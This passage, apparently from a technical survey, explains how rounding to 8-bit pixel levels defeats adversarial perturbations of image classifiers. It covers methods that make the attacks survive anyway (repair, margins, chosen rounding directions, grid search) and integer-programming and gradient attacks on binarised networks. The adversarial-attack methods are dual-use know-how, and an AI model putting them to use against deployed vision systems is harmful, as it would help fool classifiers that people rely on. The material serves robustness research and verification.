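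Rounding harms minimal perturbations most, for two reasons. A minimum-norm attack stops at about the point where the wrong class's score equals the right one's, so even a slight loss of effect can undo it. Many of its changes are also smaller than half an intensity level, and rounding to the nearest level removes them.

### Small changes on large images

The more pixels an image has, the less each one tends to change. The table starts from the mean L2 distances that Carlini and Wagner report for their attack with the easiest wrong label. Dividing these by the square root of the number of pixel values and converting to levels gives the root-mean-square change per value. Each colour channel of a pixel counts as a separate value. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs.

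| Images | Values per image | Mean L2 distance | Root-mean-square change, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 1.36 | 12.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| ImageNet | 268,203 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

If an ImageNet perturbation of this size changed every value equally, rounding would remove all of it. Real perturbations are uneven, so some of the larger changes remain after rounding.

Carlini and Wagner say rounding slightly degrades their adversarial examples. They report that their greedy repair, which changes one pixel value at a time, never failed for any of their attacks.

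They also observe that rounding rarely affects the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.1. That budget is 25.5 levels, so rounding alters each change by only half a level, or 2%. The method also uses the whole budget even when a smaller change would be enough, which moves many images well past the decision boundary. With a budget of a whole number of levels, its output needs no rounding.

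### Attack success before and after conversion

Bu, Duan and colleagues studied the problem systematically in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*. They distinguish the network, which takes real numbers, from the complete classifier, which takes an image file and rescales its pixels for the network. An attack on the network produces real numbers. Converting these to whole levels and rescaling them again gives the network a slightly different input. They call the largest such difference the discretisation error. It was about half a level for most of the attacks they tried to improve. The discretisation problem arises when the difference changes the label.

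They analysed 25 published attacks and ten published verification methods. Of these 35 methods, 34 search among continuous inputs, and 29 do not address the discretisation problem. For 23 of those 29, the user cannot easily avoid the problem by changing a setting.

Bu and colleagues then ran 20 publicly available tools with their default settings and converted the results to whole levels. Fourteen tools lost some of their successes, and eight lost more than half. The table shows a selection:

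| Tool | Images | Success before conversion | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | ImageNet | 100% | 100% |
| L-BFGS | ImageNet | 100% | 77% |
| DeepFool | ImageNet | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | ImageNet | 100% | 10% |
| Planet, an exact checker | MNIST | 100% | 46% |
| MIPVerify | MNIST | 42% | 0% |

The tools attacked different networks, so the rows cannot be used to rank them. The Carlini-Wagner code for ImageNet also lacked the greedy repair, which explains how 90% of its attacks could fail even though Carlini and Wagner had reported no failures.

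The basic iterative method repeats the fast gradient sign step, and here each step was a whole number of levels, so conversion changed nothing. Bu and colleagues also ran a version from another software library that, by default, finishes with a binary search between the original and the adversarial image to find a closer example. With this search on, the reduced distance made the attacks fragile, and 90% of the successful ones failed after conversion.

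Rounding can defeat an attack even when the changes are large. In a test on MNIST, the Carlini-Wagner attack changed pixels by a root-mean-square average of about 17 levels, yet only 23% of the perturbations still worked after rounding. The perturbed images were so close to the decision boundary that an error of half a level per pixel was enough to move most of them back across it.

None of the 42 adversarial examples found by MIPVerify, the integer-programming tool of Tjeng and colleagues, remained adversarial after conversion. The same effect probably explains this result, because a solver that minimises the distance over continuous pixels returns a point on the boundary, or as close to it as its tolerances allow. Other quantised images nearby may still have fooled the network, so the result does not show that the 42 original images were safe. A continuous counterexample therefore does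 not settle whether a nearby image file can fool the network.

### How much of a perturbation survives

Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, worked out how rounding affects the size of a perturbation. They model it as a random direction with L2 norm ρ, measured in levels, over n pixel values. If the changes are much larger than a level, the rounding errors spread evenly between −1/2 and 1/2. The mean square of such an error is 1/12, so the expected squared norm after rounding is

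ρ² + n/12.

This formula fails for small perturbations, because the rounding error then depends on the change. A change of 0.3, for example, always rounds to zero. With many pixel values, the changes closely follow a normal distribution with standard deviation ρ/√n, and only those larger than half a level remain after rounding.

The table applies this model to perturbations of different sizes. The last column gives the share of a linear classifier's score change that remains after rounding when each pixel moves in proportion to its weight, as in the L2 optimum.

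| Root-mean-square change before rounding, in levels | Values still changed | Root-mean-square change after | Effect on the score that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00006% | 0.001 | 0.003% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.11 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 9.6% | 0.31 | 66% |
| 0.4 | 21% | 0.46 | 92% |
| 1.0 | 62% | 1.04 | 100% |

At 0.1, rounding an ImageNet perturbation usually returns the original image. Rounding shrinks the perturbation below about 0.28 and enlarges it above that. At 0.4, the perturbation grows but loses 8% of its effect, which is enough to restore the original label because a minimal perturbation only just changes it. At 1.0, the average effect is unchanged, but rounding errors can still strengthen or weaken the effect on an individual image. These figures are only a guide, because real perturbations do not point in random directions and networks are not linear.

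The fast gradient sign method behaves differently because it moves every pixel by the same amount. Rounding removes the whole perturbation if the budget is below half a level, and increases every change to a full level if the budget is between half a level and one level.

Researchers disagree about whether an attacker has to produce whole levels. The organisers of a 2017 attack competition assumed that attackers could choose the exact floating-point numbers that the network receives. Bonnet and colleagues object that an attacker can know a network's internals without having access to them. An attacker can build a copy of the network, but still has to submit an image file to the real classifier. If attackers could submit arbitrary numbers, a classifier could block most published attacks just by checking whether its input lies on the grid.

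### Coarser grids as a defence

Since rounding removes small changes, a defender might round inputs to a coarser grid. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, tested this against a perturbation budget of three levels, using between 2 and 20 values per colour channel. They used Floyd-Steinberg dithering, which rounds one pixel at a time and passes the rounding error to neighbouring pixels, keeping the average brightness of an area about the same.

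Without a defence, PGD reduced the classification accuracy of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, from 94.9% to zero. When each channel was limited to three values, accuracy was 91.7% on unperturbed images and 87.8% under the same attack. With 20 values, accuracy under attack was 7.9%, even though neighbouring values were more than 13 levels apart.

Some small changes survive rounding to a coarse grid because the original pixels do not lie on it. A pixel close to a rounding threshold needs only a small change to cross it. On the 8-bit grid, by contrast, every original pixel is exactly half a level from the nearest threshold.

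A simple blur also worked as a defence, keeping accuracy at 88.6% under PGD. Under a stronger attack designed to survive image processing, however, accuracy was 69.7% with blur alone and 79.6% with three-value dithering followed by blur. Belousov and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the dithering and adjusted for it, and report that the defence remained effective.

### Rounding to the nearest level

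An attacker has three main ways to get a quantised image. The simplest is to run the attack on continuous pixels, round every value to the nearest level and check the label. If rounding restores the original label, the attacker can repair the image or run the attack again with a margin.

Bu and colleagues retested the greedy repair on MNIST. With a limit of 200,000 search steps, it raised the share of attacks that worked after rounding from 23% to 99.7%, while the mean squared change grew by less than 1%. With different attack settings, it raised the share from 60% to 100% in 237 steps. The repair uses the network's gradient often, so it does not suit attackers who can only submit images and read the scores.

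With a margin, the attack continues until the wrong class leads by a chosen amount. Bu and colleagues tried this with the Carlini-Wagner attack on ImageNet:

| Margin | Success after conversion | L2 distance, relative to no margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1 |
| Moderate | 99% | About 2 |
| Larger | 100% | About 2.9 |

The margin makes the attack reliable, but its perturbations are no longer close to minimal.

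Rounding moves each pixel by at most half a level, so it changes a linear classifier's score by at most half the sum of the absolute weights. A perturbation that crosses the decision boundary by that margin therefore always works after rounding. In practice, a much smaller margin is usually enough if the pixel changes are larger than about one level, because most rounding errors cancel. Their combined effect is then typically the L2 norm of the weights divided by √12. With 268,203 equal weights, that is about 900 times smaller than the worst case.

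### Choosing the direction for each pixel

Bonnet and colleagues choose whether to round each pixel value up or down, instead of always rounding to the nearest level. With n values, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, too many to try, so they use the gradient at the continuous solution to estimate how much each pixel's rounding affects the classifier.

Suppose the attack raises one pixel by 0.3 levels and another by 1.3, and a one-level increase in either pixel helps the attack equally. Rounding up instead of down adds 1 to the squared L2 norm for the first pixel and 3 for the second, so rounding up the first is better.

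The method has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient once, at the continuous solution.
2. Set each pixel to whichever of its two values is closer to the original.
3. Rank the pixels for which the other value would help the attack by the extra squared distance per unit of estimated benefit.
4. Use a binary search to decide how far down the ranking to switch pixels, checking the label with the real network each time.

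On ImageNet, the binary search needed at most 18 runs of the network. The gradient often estimated the real effect on ordinary networks poorly, so Bonnet and colleagues use it only for the ranking.

The tests used 1,000 ImageNet images. On ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, rounding to the nearest level ruined all four attacks. With the method, the fast gradient sign method did at least as well as with continuous pixels, and its success rate was 10 percentage points higher at a root-mean-square change of 0.4 levels. The other attacks, including PGD and Carlini-Wagner, did slightly worse than with continuous pixels, and the differences between them became small.

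Four of their examples show how the distances change. They come from PGD attacks on ResNet-50, a larger classifier, and on a version of it after adversarial training. The figures are root-mean-square changes in levels:

| Original label | Ordinary network, nearest level | Ordinary, chosen direction | Robust network, nearest level | Robust, chosen direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street sign | 0.23: fails | 0.32 | 7.16: fails | 6.91 |
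| Baseball | 0.31: fails | 0.51 | 9.84: fails | 9.68 |
| Zebra | 0.33: fails | 0.42 | 9.09 | 8.79 |
| School bus | 0.33: fails | 0.45 | 12.06: fails | 11.82 |

All eight images fooled the network when the rounding directions were chosen. Compared with rounding to the nearest level, choosing the directions made the perturbations 27% to 65% larger on the ordinary network and slightly smaller on the robust one. Three of the four robust examples failed when rounded to the nearest level, despite changes of 7 to 12 levels, so rounding can undo large perturbations here too.

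In *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, Bonnet and colleagues no longer restrict each pixel to two values.

Checking the label is harder for attackers who prepare an image on one network to fool another. In *DMS*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) address this case by rounding each pixel in the direction the gradient favours, and they add a second method for when this fails. Across two datasets, ten models and 14 attacks, they report better success rates than with rounding to the nearest level, always rounding down or always rounding up.

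### Searching on the grid

The remaining option is to keep the image on the grid during the search, so that later steps can correct for earlier rounding. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, measured the benefit with their boundary projection attack. This attack first crosses the decision boundary and then moves along it to reduce the L2 distance. They compared three ways of rounding on ImageNet, with 100 steps per image. All three fooled the network on every image:

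| When the attack rounds | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|
| Only at the end | 1.43 |
| After every step | 0.32 |
| After every step, with adjusted step lengths | 0.28 |

Rounding undoes a very short step, so Zhang and colleagues enforce a minimum step length while the image still has its original label. Once the image is misclassified, they scale each step so that the rounded image is the intended distance from the original.

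An L2 distance of 0.28 is about 71 levels, so the squared norm is about 5,100. A quantised perturbation of that size can change at most 5,100 of the 268,203 values, or 1.9%.

How an attack rounds also affects its results. Bonnet and colleagues modified DDN, an attack that lengthens the perturbation while the model still predicts the original label and shortens it once the label is wrong. Rounding to the nearest level after every step gave the worst results. Choosing whether to round each value up or down gave better results when done once at the end, and the best results when done after every step.

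Bu and colleagues' attack, DFA, uses only whole numbers and needs the classifier's probabilities but not its gradient. It starts with five random perturbations within an L-infinity budget and scores each by how close it comes to the desired wrong label. To make a new perturbation, it copies one of the best two and redraws a few randomly chosen pixel values, from ranges narrowed to exclude values that did badly. After adding three new perturbations, it keeps the best five and repeats.

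The main tests used 200 MNIST images with a budget of 64 levels and 100 ImageNet images with a budget of 10. DFA fooled the MNIST network every time, with or without a chosen target. The ImageNet results after conversion were:

| Attack | Any wrong label | Chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| DFA | 99% | 96% |
| Basic iterative method | 100% | 99% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 68% | 24% |

DFA needed an average of 4,746 queries per ImageNet image to produce any wrong label and 12,740 to produce a chosen one. The basic iterative method did slightly better, so an attacker who has the gradient can simply use whole-level steps. Both attacks search for any successful perturbation within a fixed budget, so their results are weak evidence about the minimum distortion.

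### What each method guarantees

All these methods produce valid image files, and running the classifier on the file settles whether the attack worked. They differ in what they establish about the distance:

| Method | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Round to the nearest level, with or without repair | Upper bound on the quantised minimum | Nothing proved |
| Choose the direction for each pixel | Upper bound, often a smaller one | Nothing proved |
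| Heuristic search on the grid | Upper bound | Nothing proved |
| Exact search on the grid, run to completion | Proved minimum | Proof that no quantised perturbation within the budget works |

Choosing the rounding directions does not prove that the resulting perturbation is minimal, even among the 2ⁿ nearby images, because the ranking relies on an approximate gradient and the binary search skips most of the list. The best quantised image may also lie outside this set, near another part of the decision boundary.

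An exact solution for continuous pixels can sometimes establish the minimum for quantised ones. If the continuous L-infinity minimum is 5.3 levels, no quantised adversarial perturbation can be smaller than 6. Rounding each pixel's change up or down to a whole level keeps it within 6, so if any of the resulting images fools the classifier, the minimum is 6. If none of those tested does, the minimum may still be 6, because a different image within that distance may work. Solving the program exactly with pixel levels as whole-number variables can decide this.

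## Binarised networks: an integer program against a gradient-based attack

A ReLU network has a usable gradient at almost every image, but a binarised network does not. Its weights are −1 or +1, and each hidden unit outputs +1 if its weighted sum is zero or more and −1 otherwise. A chip can then replace most multiplications with operations on single bits, which suits phones and other small devices.

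The two-valued units also suit integer programming. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina, 2018) formulates the attack on a binarised network as an integer program. It compares this approach with a gradient-based attack and with IProp, a faster heuristic introduced in the same paper, which solves many small integer programs.

### Why the gradient fails

The sign function jumps at zero, where its derivative is undefined, and has a derivative of zero everywhere else. A very small change to a pixel normally leaves every hidden unit, and therefore the class scores, unchanged. The gradient is then zero, so an attack that follows it never changes the input.

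Training by gradient descent has the same problem. The usual remedy is to compute the gradient with a substitute for the sign function:

g(z) = z if z is between −1 and 1, and sign(z) otherwise.

The substitute has a slope of 1 between −1 and 1 and 0 elsewhere. Gradient-based attacks can also use it, but the gradients it gives can point in the wrong direction.

Suppose a network has a single input pixel, x = 0.5, which an attack can change by at most 0.2. Its three hidden units output sign(x − 0.8), sign(x − 0.9) and sign(0.4 − x). The wrong class's score minus the right class's score is the sum of these outputs plus 2.

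| Pixel value | Lead in the real network | Lead with the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 (original) | −1 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | −1 | 1.4 |

With the substitute, the lead is x + 0.7, so the attack raises the pixel. In the real network, raising it as far as the budget allows changes nothing, but lowering it to 0.4 switches the third unit and changes the label. The first two units dominate the gradient even though neither can switch within the budget.

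Khalil and colleagues show a similar mismatch in a network with three hidden layers of 30 units. They varied one input over a small range and plotted the two class scores, which behaved very differently in the real network and in the version with the substitute.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend computing the scores with the real function and using the substitute only for the gradient. When they used a substitute for both, their attacks were many times less effective or failed completely. Khalil and colleagues describe taking the gradient from the approximate network, which suggests they used the substitute for both. If so, their gradient-based attack was weaker than it needed to be. But in the one-pixel example both versions fail, because all three sums lie between −1 and 1 and the slope is +1 in both.

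### The integer program

The integer program describes the real network and needs no substitute. Each hidden unit has a weighted sum z, with known bounds l and u, and a binary variable h, which is 1 if the unit outputs +1 and 0 if it outputs −1. The output is therefore 2h − 1. With c for the original class and t for the target, the program is:

- maximise f_t − f_c
- in the first hidden layer, z = sum of wᵢ(xᵢ + δᵢ)
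- in each later layer, including the class scores, z = sum of wᵢ(2hᵢ − 1)
- for every hidden unit, z ≤ u·h and z ≥ l·(1 − h)
- for every pixel, −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1
- every h is 0 or 1.

Khalil and colleagues also include batch normalisation, a rescaling of each weighted sum that helps binarised networks train. It is linear after training, so it adds no binary variables. The perturbation δ is continuous; restricting the pixels to 256 levels would add a whole-number variable for each pixel.

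The fourth line contains the big-M constraints. They keep z between 0 and u if h = 1, and between l and 0 if h = 0. At exactly z = 0 they allow either value of h, although the real unit outputs +1. The solver could set h = 0 there, so running the network on the perturbed image is a useful way to confirm the label.

This program maximises the target's lead at a fixed budget rather than minimising the norm, so the perturbation that the solver returns may be much larger than necessary. *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (Singh, Saeedi and Zhang, 2026) instead minimises the number of flipped pixels, for images whose pixels are only 0 or 1. It states the problem in a form that quantum annealers and similar hardware accept.

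A maximum of zero or less proves only that this target class cannot score higher than the original class. Khalil and colleagues always chose the class with the second-highest score on the original image as the target, so an allowed perturbation might still have produced another wrong label.

The relaxation of this program is weak. Suppose a unit has 100 inputs from the previous layer, so that l = −100 and u = 100, and its sum is −10. The real unit outputs −1, but in the relaxation the constraint z ≥ l·(1 − h) becomes −10 ≥ −100(1 − h), which allows h = 0.9 and an output of 0.8. When many units can nearly reverse their outputs, the bound on the lead is far above any lead the network can produce, and the solver has to branch many times to lower it. Kim and Luedtke also attribute the difficulty to the big-M constraints, and they propose stronger formulations.

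A small budget helps mainly in the first layer. With 784 pixels, weights of ±1 and ε = 0.01, a first-layer sum can change by at most 7.84 before batch normalisation. If a unit's sum starts more than 7.84 from its threshold, the unit cannot switch, so its binary variable is fixed.

### IProp: one small program per layer

IProp avoids solving the whole network at once by working backwards from the last hidden layer. Only units whose weights into the two classes differ affect the target's lead. If a unit has weight +1 into the target and −1 into the original class, its ideal output is +1; if the weights are the other way round, it is −1. Setting every such unit to its ideal output would give the largest conceivable lead, but usually no perturbation within the budget can do that. IProp therefore tries to correct a few units at a time:

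1. Run the current image through the network and note which units in the last hidden layer already have their ideal outputs.
2. Pick a few of the others at random. The goal is to switch these while keeping the units that are already right.
3. Solve an integer program for the layer before, choosing the outputs that achieve as many of these goals as possible. Among equally good solutions, prefer the one that changes the fewest units.
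4. Use that solution as the goal for the previous layer, and continue back to the first hidden layer.
5. Solve a final program for a perturbation, within the budget and the pixel range, that achieves as many of the first layer's goals as possible.
6. Run the perturbed image through the real network. Keep the perturbation if the target's lead has improved, and otherwise return to the previous best.

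The procedure repeats until time runs out or it reaches a local optimum. Step 2 initially picks 5% of the layer's units, and this number halves after every five attempts without an improvement.

The small programs are still NP-hard in theory, but the solver finished them in a few seconds for networks with two to five hidden layers and 100 to 500 units per layer. Khalil and colleagues stopped any that took more than ten seconds.

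The search as a whole is not exact, even though each small program is solved exactly. A solution for one layer may require outputs that the previous layer cannot produce, when another equally good solution might have worked. Step 6 ensures that any reported success is real, but a failure does not rule out an adversarial perturbation of the image.

### Results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

Khalil and colleagues used 100 test images from MNIST and 100 from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 units each, and networks with three, four or five hidden layers of 100 units each. The networks' accuracy was 90% to 95% on MNIST and 80% to 90% on Fashion-MNIST. The gradient-based attack was the iterated fast gradient sign method, which repeats the sign step.

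At a budget of 0.01, or about two and a half pixel levels, the solver found the optimum for every test image on the network with two layers of 100 units, in 27 seconds on average. With two layers of 200, the average was 777 seconds, almost 29 times as long for twice the width. At larger budgets, most runs reached the limit of 1,800 seconds and returned only the best perturbation found so far. (The paper also mentions a three-minute limit for all methods, but an average of 777 seconds is possible only under the longer one.)

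On the small networks and budgets where the exact program finished, IProp changed the label almost as often as the optimal perturbation did. It beat the gradient-based attack on nearly all the networks at the budgets tested, which included 0.005, just over one pixel level. The gradient-based attack improved little after about 30 seconds, and IProp typically overtook it a few seconds later.

Starting IProp from a perturbation that the gradient-based attack had found in five seconds could raise IProp's success rate considerably.

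The exact optima are the strongest evidence here because they prove that the gradient-based attack missed perturbations that existed, but they cover only the smallest cases. The other cases compare only two heuristics, IProp and a single gradient-based attack from 2016. The abstract of the conference version of *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* calls that attack PGD, but it is nearly the same method as PGD under an L-infinity budget, so PGD does not count as a second competing method.

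### Later gradient-based attacks

PGD can also fail on binarised networks even when the substitute points in a useful direction. It usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which first converts the class scores into probabilities. If the right class leads by 150 points, the probability of any other class is at most about 10⁻⁶⁵, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero, so the gradient is zero too. Sums of many ±1 terms can easily produce leads this large.

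Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, multiply all the scores by the same positive number before computing the loss. Multiplying by 1/50, for example, reduces a lead of 150 to 3 and raises the trailing class's probability from zero to about 5%. The order of the classes stays the same, so an image that fools the rescaled network also fools the original.

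They offer two ways to choose the multiplier. One brings the average response of the scores to a change in the pixels to 1, then makes sure that the right class's probability stays at least 0.01 below certainty. The other tries many values and takes the one for which the gradient is most sensitive to changes in the image. The table shows the accuracy that remained on two CIFAR-10 networks with binary weights and activations, using the first way and an L-infinity budget of 8/255:

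| Network | No attack | PGD, one start | PGD, 20 starts | Rescaled PGD, one start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.67% | 8.57% | 1.94% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16 | 89.69% | 78.01% | 59.26% | 0.01% |

Ordinary PGD would have made the VGG-16 network look very robust, when it had almost no robustness at this budget.

Gupta and Ajanthan also compared their attack, rescaled PGD, with IProp on an MNIST network with five layers of 100 units. Rescaled PGD changed more labels at every budget they plotted, so the later, gradient-based attack reversed IProp's advantage on this network. They had no exact optima, so both attacks may have missed perturbations.

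Rescaling does not explain why the earlier gradient-based attack did worse than IProp. Khalil and colleagues describe the attack as following the difference between the two scores without converting them to probabilities, so vanishing probabilities should not have affected it. A more likely cause is that it used the substitute to compute the scores.

An ordinary gradient-based attack is enough to break some binarised networks. *ARBiBench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested seven kinds of binarised ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.03. Ordinary PGD left them with 0% to 4.6% of their original accuracy, compared with 7.9% for the full-precision network. On ImageNet, the binarised networks held up better than the full-precision one. How well gradient-based attacks work therefore depends on the particular network, not just on whether it is binarised.

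*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) improves the substitute by computing the gradient as if each unit were a smooth S-shaped curve with a slope of 1 − tanh²(αz). A larger α gives more weight to units close to switching. In the one-pixel example, the attack still raises the pixel at α = 1, but at α = 5 the overall slope is about −0.5, so the attack correctly lowers it. Jia and Rinard adjust α during training to the value that makes PGD succeed most often.

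The choice of substitute gradient also matters in spiking networks, whose units also have only two outputs. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) reports that this choice greatly affects the attack's success rate, and *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) adapts the substitute to each network's internal values.

Jia and Rinard also built an exact checker, so they could measure what PGD still missed. The checker uses a logic solver instead of an integer program and works on networks trained to be easy to check. It gave an answer for every image, in less than 0.2 seconds on average, even on convolutional networks larger than those that had taken Khalil and colleagues many minutes per image.

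On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, PGD with the standard substitute g missed 48% of the images that were correctly classified but vulnerable. It missed 43% with α = 1 and 31% with the adjusted α. Each figure comes from a different network, trained with the same substitute that the attack used, so the improvement is not due to the attack alone.

The next table gives the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed on smaller networks, with the adjusted α for the binarised ones. The ReLU networks have the same architecture and come from earlier work by another team. The ReLU figures are upper limits, because images on which the exact checker timed out count as vulnerable.

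| Images | Budget | Binarised network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 51% | 18% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 51% | 68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 37% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 30% | 32% |

Even with a better substitute, PGD missed between three and five of every ten vulnerable images on the binarised networks. The sign function is probably only part of the reason. These networks also round their inputs to a coarse grid, a step that also lacks a useful gradient. At the larger budget on each dataset, PGD may have missed just as many on the ReLU networks, whose gradients need no substitute.

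## Binarised networks with 256 input levels under L1, L2 and L-infinity limits

Khalil and colleagues let each pixel take any real value within an L-infinity budget, so their solver can return an image that no 8-bit file can store. Kim and Luedtke restrict pixel values to multiples of 1/q, with q = 255 for 8-bit images. Their program accepts a budget in any of the three norms, though most of their tests use L1.

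### Pixel variables and layer constraints

Each pixel again has a value xᵢ between 0 and 1 and an integer variable yᵢ = 255xᵢ, and the L1 and L-infinity limits become the same linear constraints as for the linear classifier. The faster form of the L2 limit uses the auxiliary variables uᵢ from the L1 constraints. Each uᵢ is at least the absolute change in its pixel, and the sum of uᵢ² is at most ε².

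Every weight in the network is −1, 0 or 1, and every bias is a whole number. The first layer rescales the pixels to run from −1 to 1, so each of its units computes

z = sum of wᵢ(2xᵢ − 1) + b.

The unit is on if z ≥ 0 and off otherwise.

Take a unit with three pixels, weights (1, 1, −1) and a bias of 0. Let S = y₁ + y₂ − y₃ be its weighted sum in levels. Then z = 2S/255 − 1, and the unit is on if S ≥ 127.5. Since S is a whole number, the unit is on if S ≥ 128 and off if S ≤ 127. With a binary variable h, which is 1 for on and 0 for off, the constraints are:

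- S ≥ 383h − 255
- S ≤ 383h + 127.

S must lie between 128 and 510 when h = 1, and between −255 and 127 when h = 0. The outer limits, −255 and 510, exclude nothing because they are the smallest and largest values S can take over the whole pixel range. For an image with pixels (100, 60, 40), S is 120, so h must be 0.

Later layers work the same way, but use the binary variables of the layer below instead of pixel levels. If the same three weights apply to units h₁, h₂ and h₃, the new unit is on if h₁ + h₂ − h₃ ≥ 1 and off if h₁ + h₂ − h₃ ≤ 0.

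### Strict inequalities without a tolerance

A unit is off when its sum z is strictly below zero, but integer programs allow only "at most" and "at least" constraints. With continuous pixels, a program can allow both states at z = 0, as Khalil and colleagues' does, or require z ≤ −0.0001 for a unit that is off. The second option excludes every image with z between −0.0001 and 0, and one of those might be adversarial.

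On the grid, no compromise is necessary. In the example, z moves in steps of 2/255, and its values closest to zero are −1/255 and 1/255. The constraints exclude only the gap between S = 127 and S = 128, which contains no images. If the bias were 1 instead of 0, z would be 2S/255, which can equal zero. The unit would then be on if S ≥ 0 and off if S ≤ −1, so only the correct state would be possible at S = 0.

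The steps are equal because all non-zero weights have the same size. With arbitrary real weights, a quantised image would still have finitely many possible sums, but two of them could be extremely close together.

The constraints are also correct only for quantised images. A continuous image with S = 127.6 satisfies neither the "on" case nor the "off" case, so the program excludes it. A proof that an image is safe therefore covers only the 256-level images within the budget, not the continuous ones between them.

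### One program that chooses the wrong label

Kim and Luedtke let the solver choose the class with the largest lead over the original class c, instead of solving a separate program for each wrong class. A binary variable p_t is 1 for the chosen class t and 0 for the others.

The lead of class t depends on the units hᵢ of the last hidden layer:

f_t − f_c = sum of (w_ti − w_ci)(2hᵢ − 1) + b_t − b_c.

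Multiplying each lead by p_t and adding up the results gives the lead of the chosen class. However, this creates products p_t·hᵢ, which are not linear. Kim and Luedtke replace each product with a new binary variable v_ti and add these constraints:

- sum of p_t over all wrong classes = 1
- v_ti ≤ p_t for every class t and unit i
- sum of v_ti over all wrong classes = hᵢ for every unit i.

If the solver chooses class 7, then p₇ = 1 and every other p_t is 0, which forces v_ti to 0 for the other classes. The last constraint then gives v₇ᵢ = hᵢ, as required. With ten classes and 100 units in the last hidden layer, this adds 909 variables, but the solver searches the rest of the network only once.

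All the weights and biases are whole numbers, so the lead is too, and a positive lead is at least 1. An upper bound below 1 therefore proves that no wrong class can win. Kim and Luedtke stop only once the bound reaches zero or less, so they may sometimes search longer than necessary.

### Fixing units that cannot switch

The layer constraints are big-M constraints, so their relaxation is weak here too. At S = 120, the relaxation allows h to be as high as 375/383, or about 0.98.

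To strengthen it, Kim and Luedtke compute the largest and smallest sums S that each unit can reach within the budget, working forwards from the pixels before they run the solver. If the largest S is 127 or less, the unit is off for every allowed image, so h can be fixed at 0. Fischetti and Jo had used a similar idea for ReLU networks.

In the first layer, this check takes no solver, because every useful level changes S by exactly 1. For the image (100, 60, 40), the unit needs eight more levels to switch on. The method depends on the norm:

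- Under L-infinity, move every pixel by the full budget in the direction that helps, stopping at the end of the pixel range.
- Under L1, round the budget down to whole levels and add that number to S, unless the pixels run out of room first.
- Under L2, spread whole levels evenly over the pixels until no more fit, as described for the linear classifier.

The table shows the results of applying these methods to the example. The unit switches on at S = 128 on the grid and at S = 127.5 with continuous pixels.

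| Budget | Largest S on the grid | Largest S with continuous pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 2 levels | 126 | 126 |
| L1, 7.65 levels (0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1) | 127 | 127.65 |
| L2, √21 levels | 127 | 127.94 |

On the grid, the unit stays off under all three budgets. With continuous pixels, it could switch on under the L1 and L2 budgets, so the program would still need the unit's binary variable.

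The difference can be much larger under L2 on a full-sized image. Kim and Luedtke start their L2 tests with a budget of 1/32, which is about eight levels (63.5 when squared). On the grid, at most 63 pixels can change by one level each, so S can change by at most 63. With continuous pixels, the attacker could spread the change over all 784 pixels and change S by up to 223 levels.

In later layers, the check sets each free unit in the previous layer to the state that raises the sum most. This takes one pass over the weights, but the bound can be too loose because there may be no image that produces all those states at once.

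### Rules for pairs of units

To tighten the later bounds, Kim and Luedtke look for rules that link two units of the same layer. There are four possible rules for units A and B:

| Rule | Inequality |
|---|---|
| A and B are never both on | h_A + h_B ≤ 1 |
| At least one of them is on | h_A + h_B ≥ 1 |
| If A is on, so is B | h_A ≤ h_B |
| If B is on, so is A | h_B ≤ h_A |

Suppose A and B are in the second layer and take their inputs from three first-layer units, the third of which is off for every image within the budget. A has weights (1, 1, 1), B has weights (−1, −1, 0), and both biases are 0. The first two inputs, o₁ and o₂, are each −1 or +1, so A's sum is o₁ + o₂ − 1 and B's is −o₁ − o₂. Each unit can be on or off, so the simple check cannot fix either one. But A is on only if o₁ and o₂ are both +1, and B is then off, so the two units are never both on.

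This rule can fix the output of a unit in the next layer. Suppose unit C adds the outputs of A and B and has a bias of −1. Since A and B cannot both be on, C's sum is at most −1 and C is always off. If they could both be on, the sum could reach 1 and C could be on.

Kim and Luedtke test whether A and B can both be on by maximising A's sum while requiring B to be on. This is an integer program, but it covers only one layer and has no big-M constraints. The solver can stop as soon as it determines whether A's sum can reach the threshold.

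A layer with 100 free units has 4,950 pairs and therefore 19,800 possible rules, too many to test routinely. Kim and Luedtke keep a list of outputs from earlier checks and skip any rule that one of these outputs breaks. They test the most promising of the remaining rules first and stop after 100 failures in a row.

They do not look for pairs in the first hidden layer. With 784 pixels and an L1 budget equivalent to a few pixels' full range, an attacker who can set each of two units to a desired value separately can usually find enough pixels to set both at once. This argument is weaker under L-infinity, where moving a unit as far as possible requires changing every pixel with a non-zero weight. Two units with different weights would need different changes, so pairs in the first layer may be more useful there.

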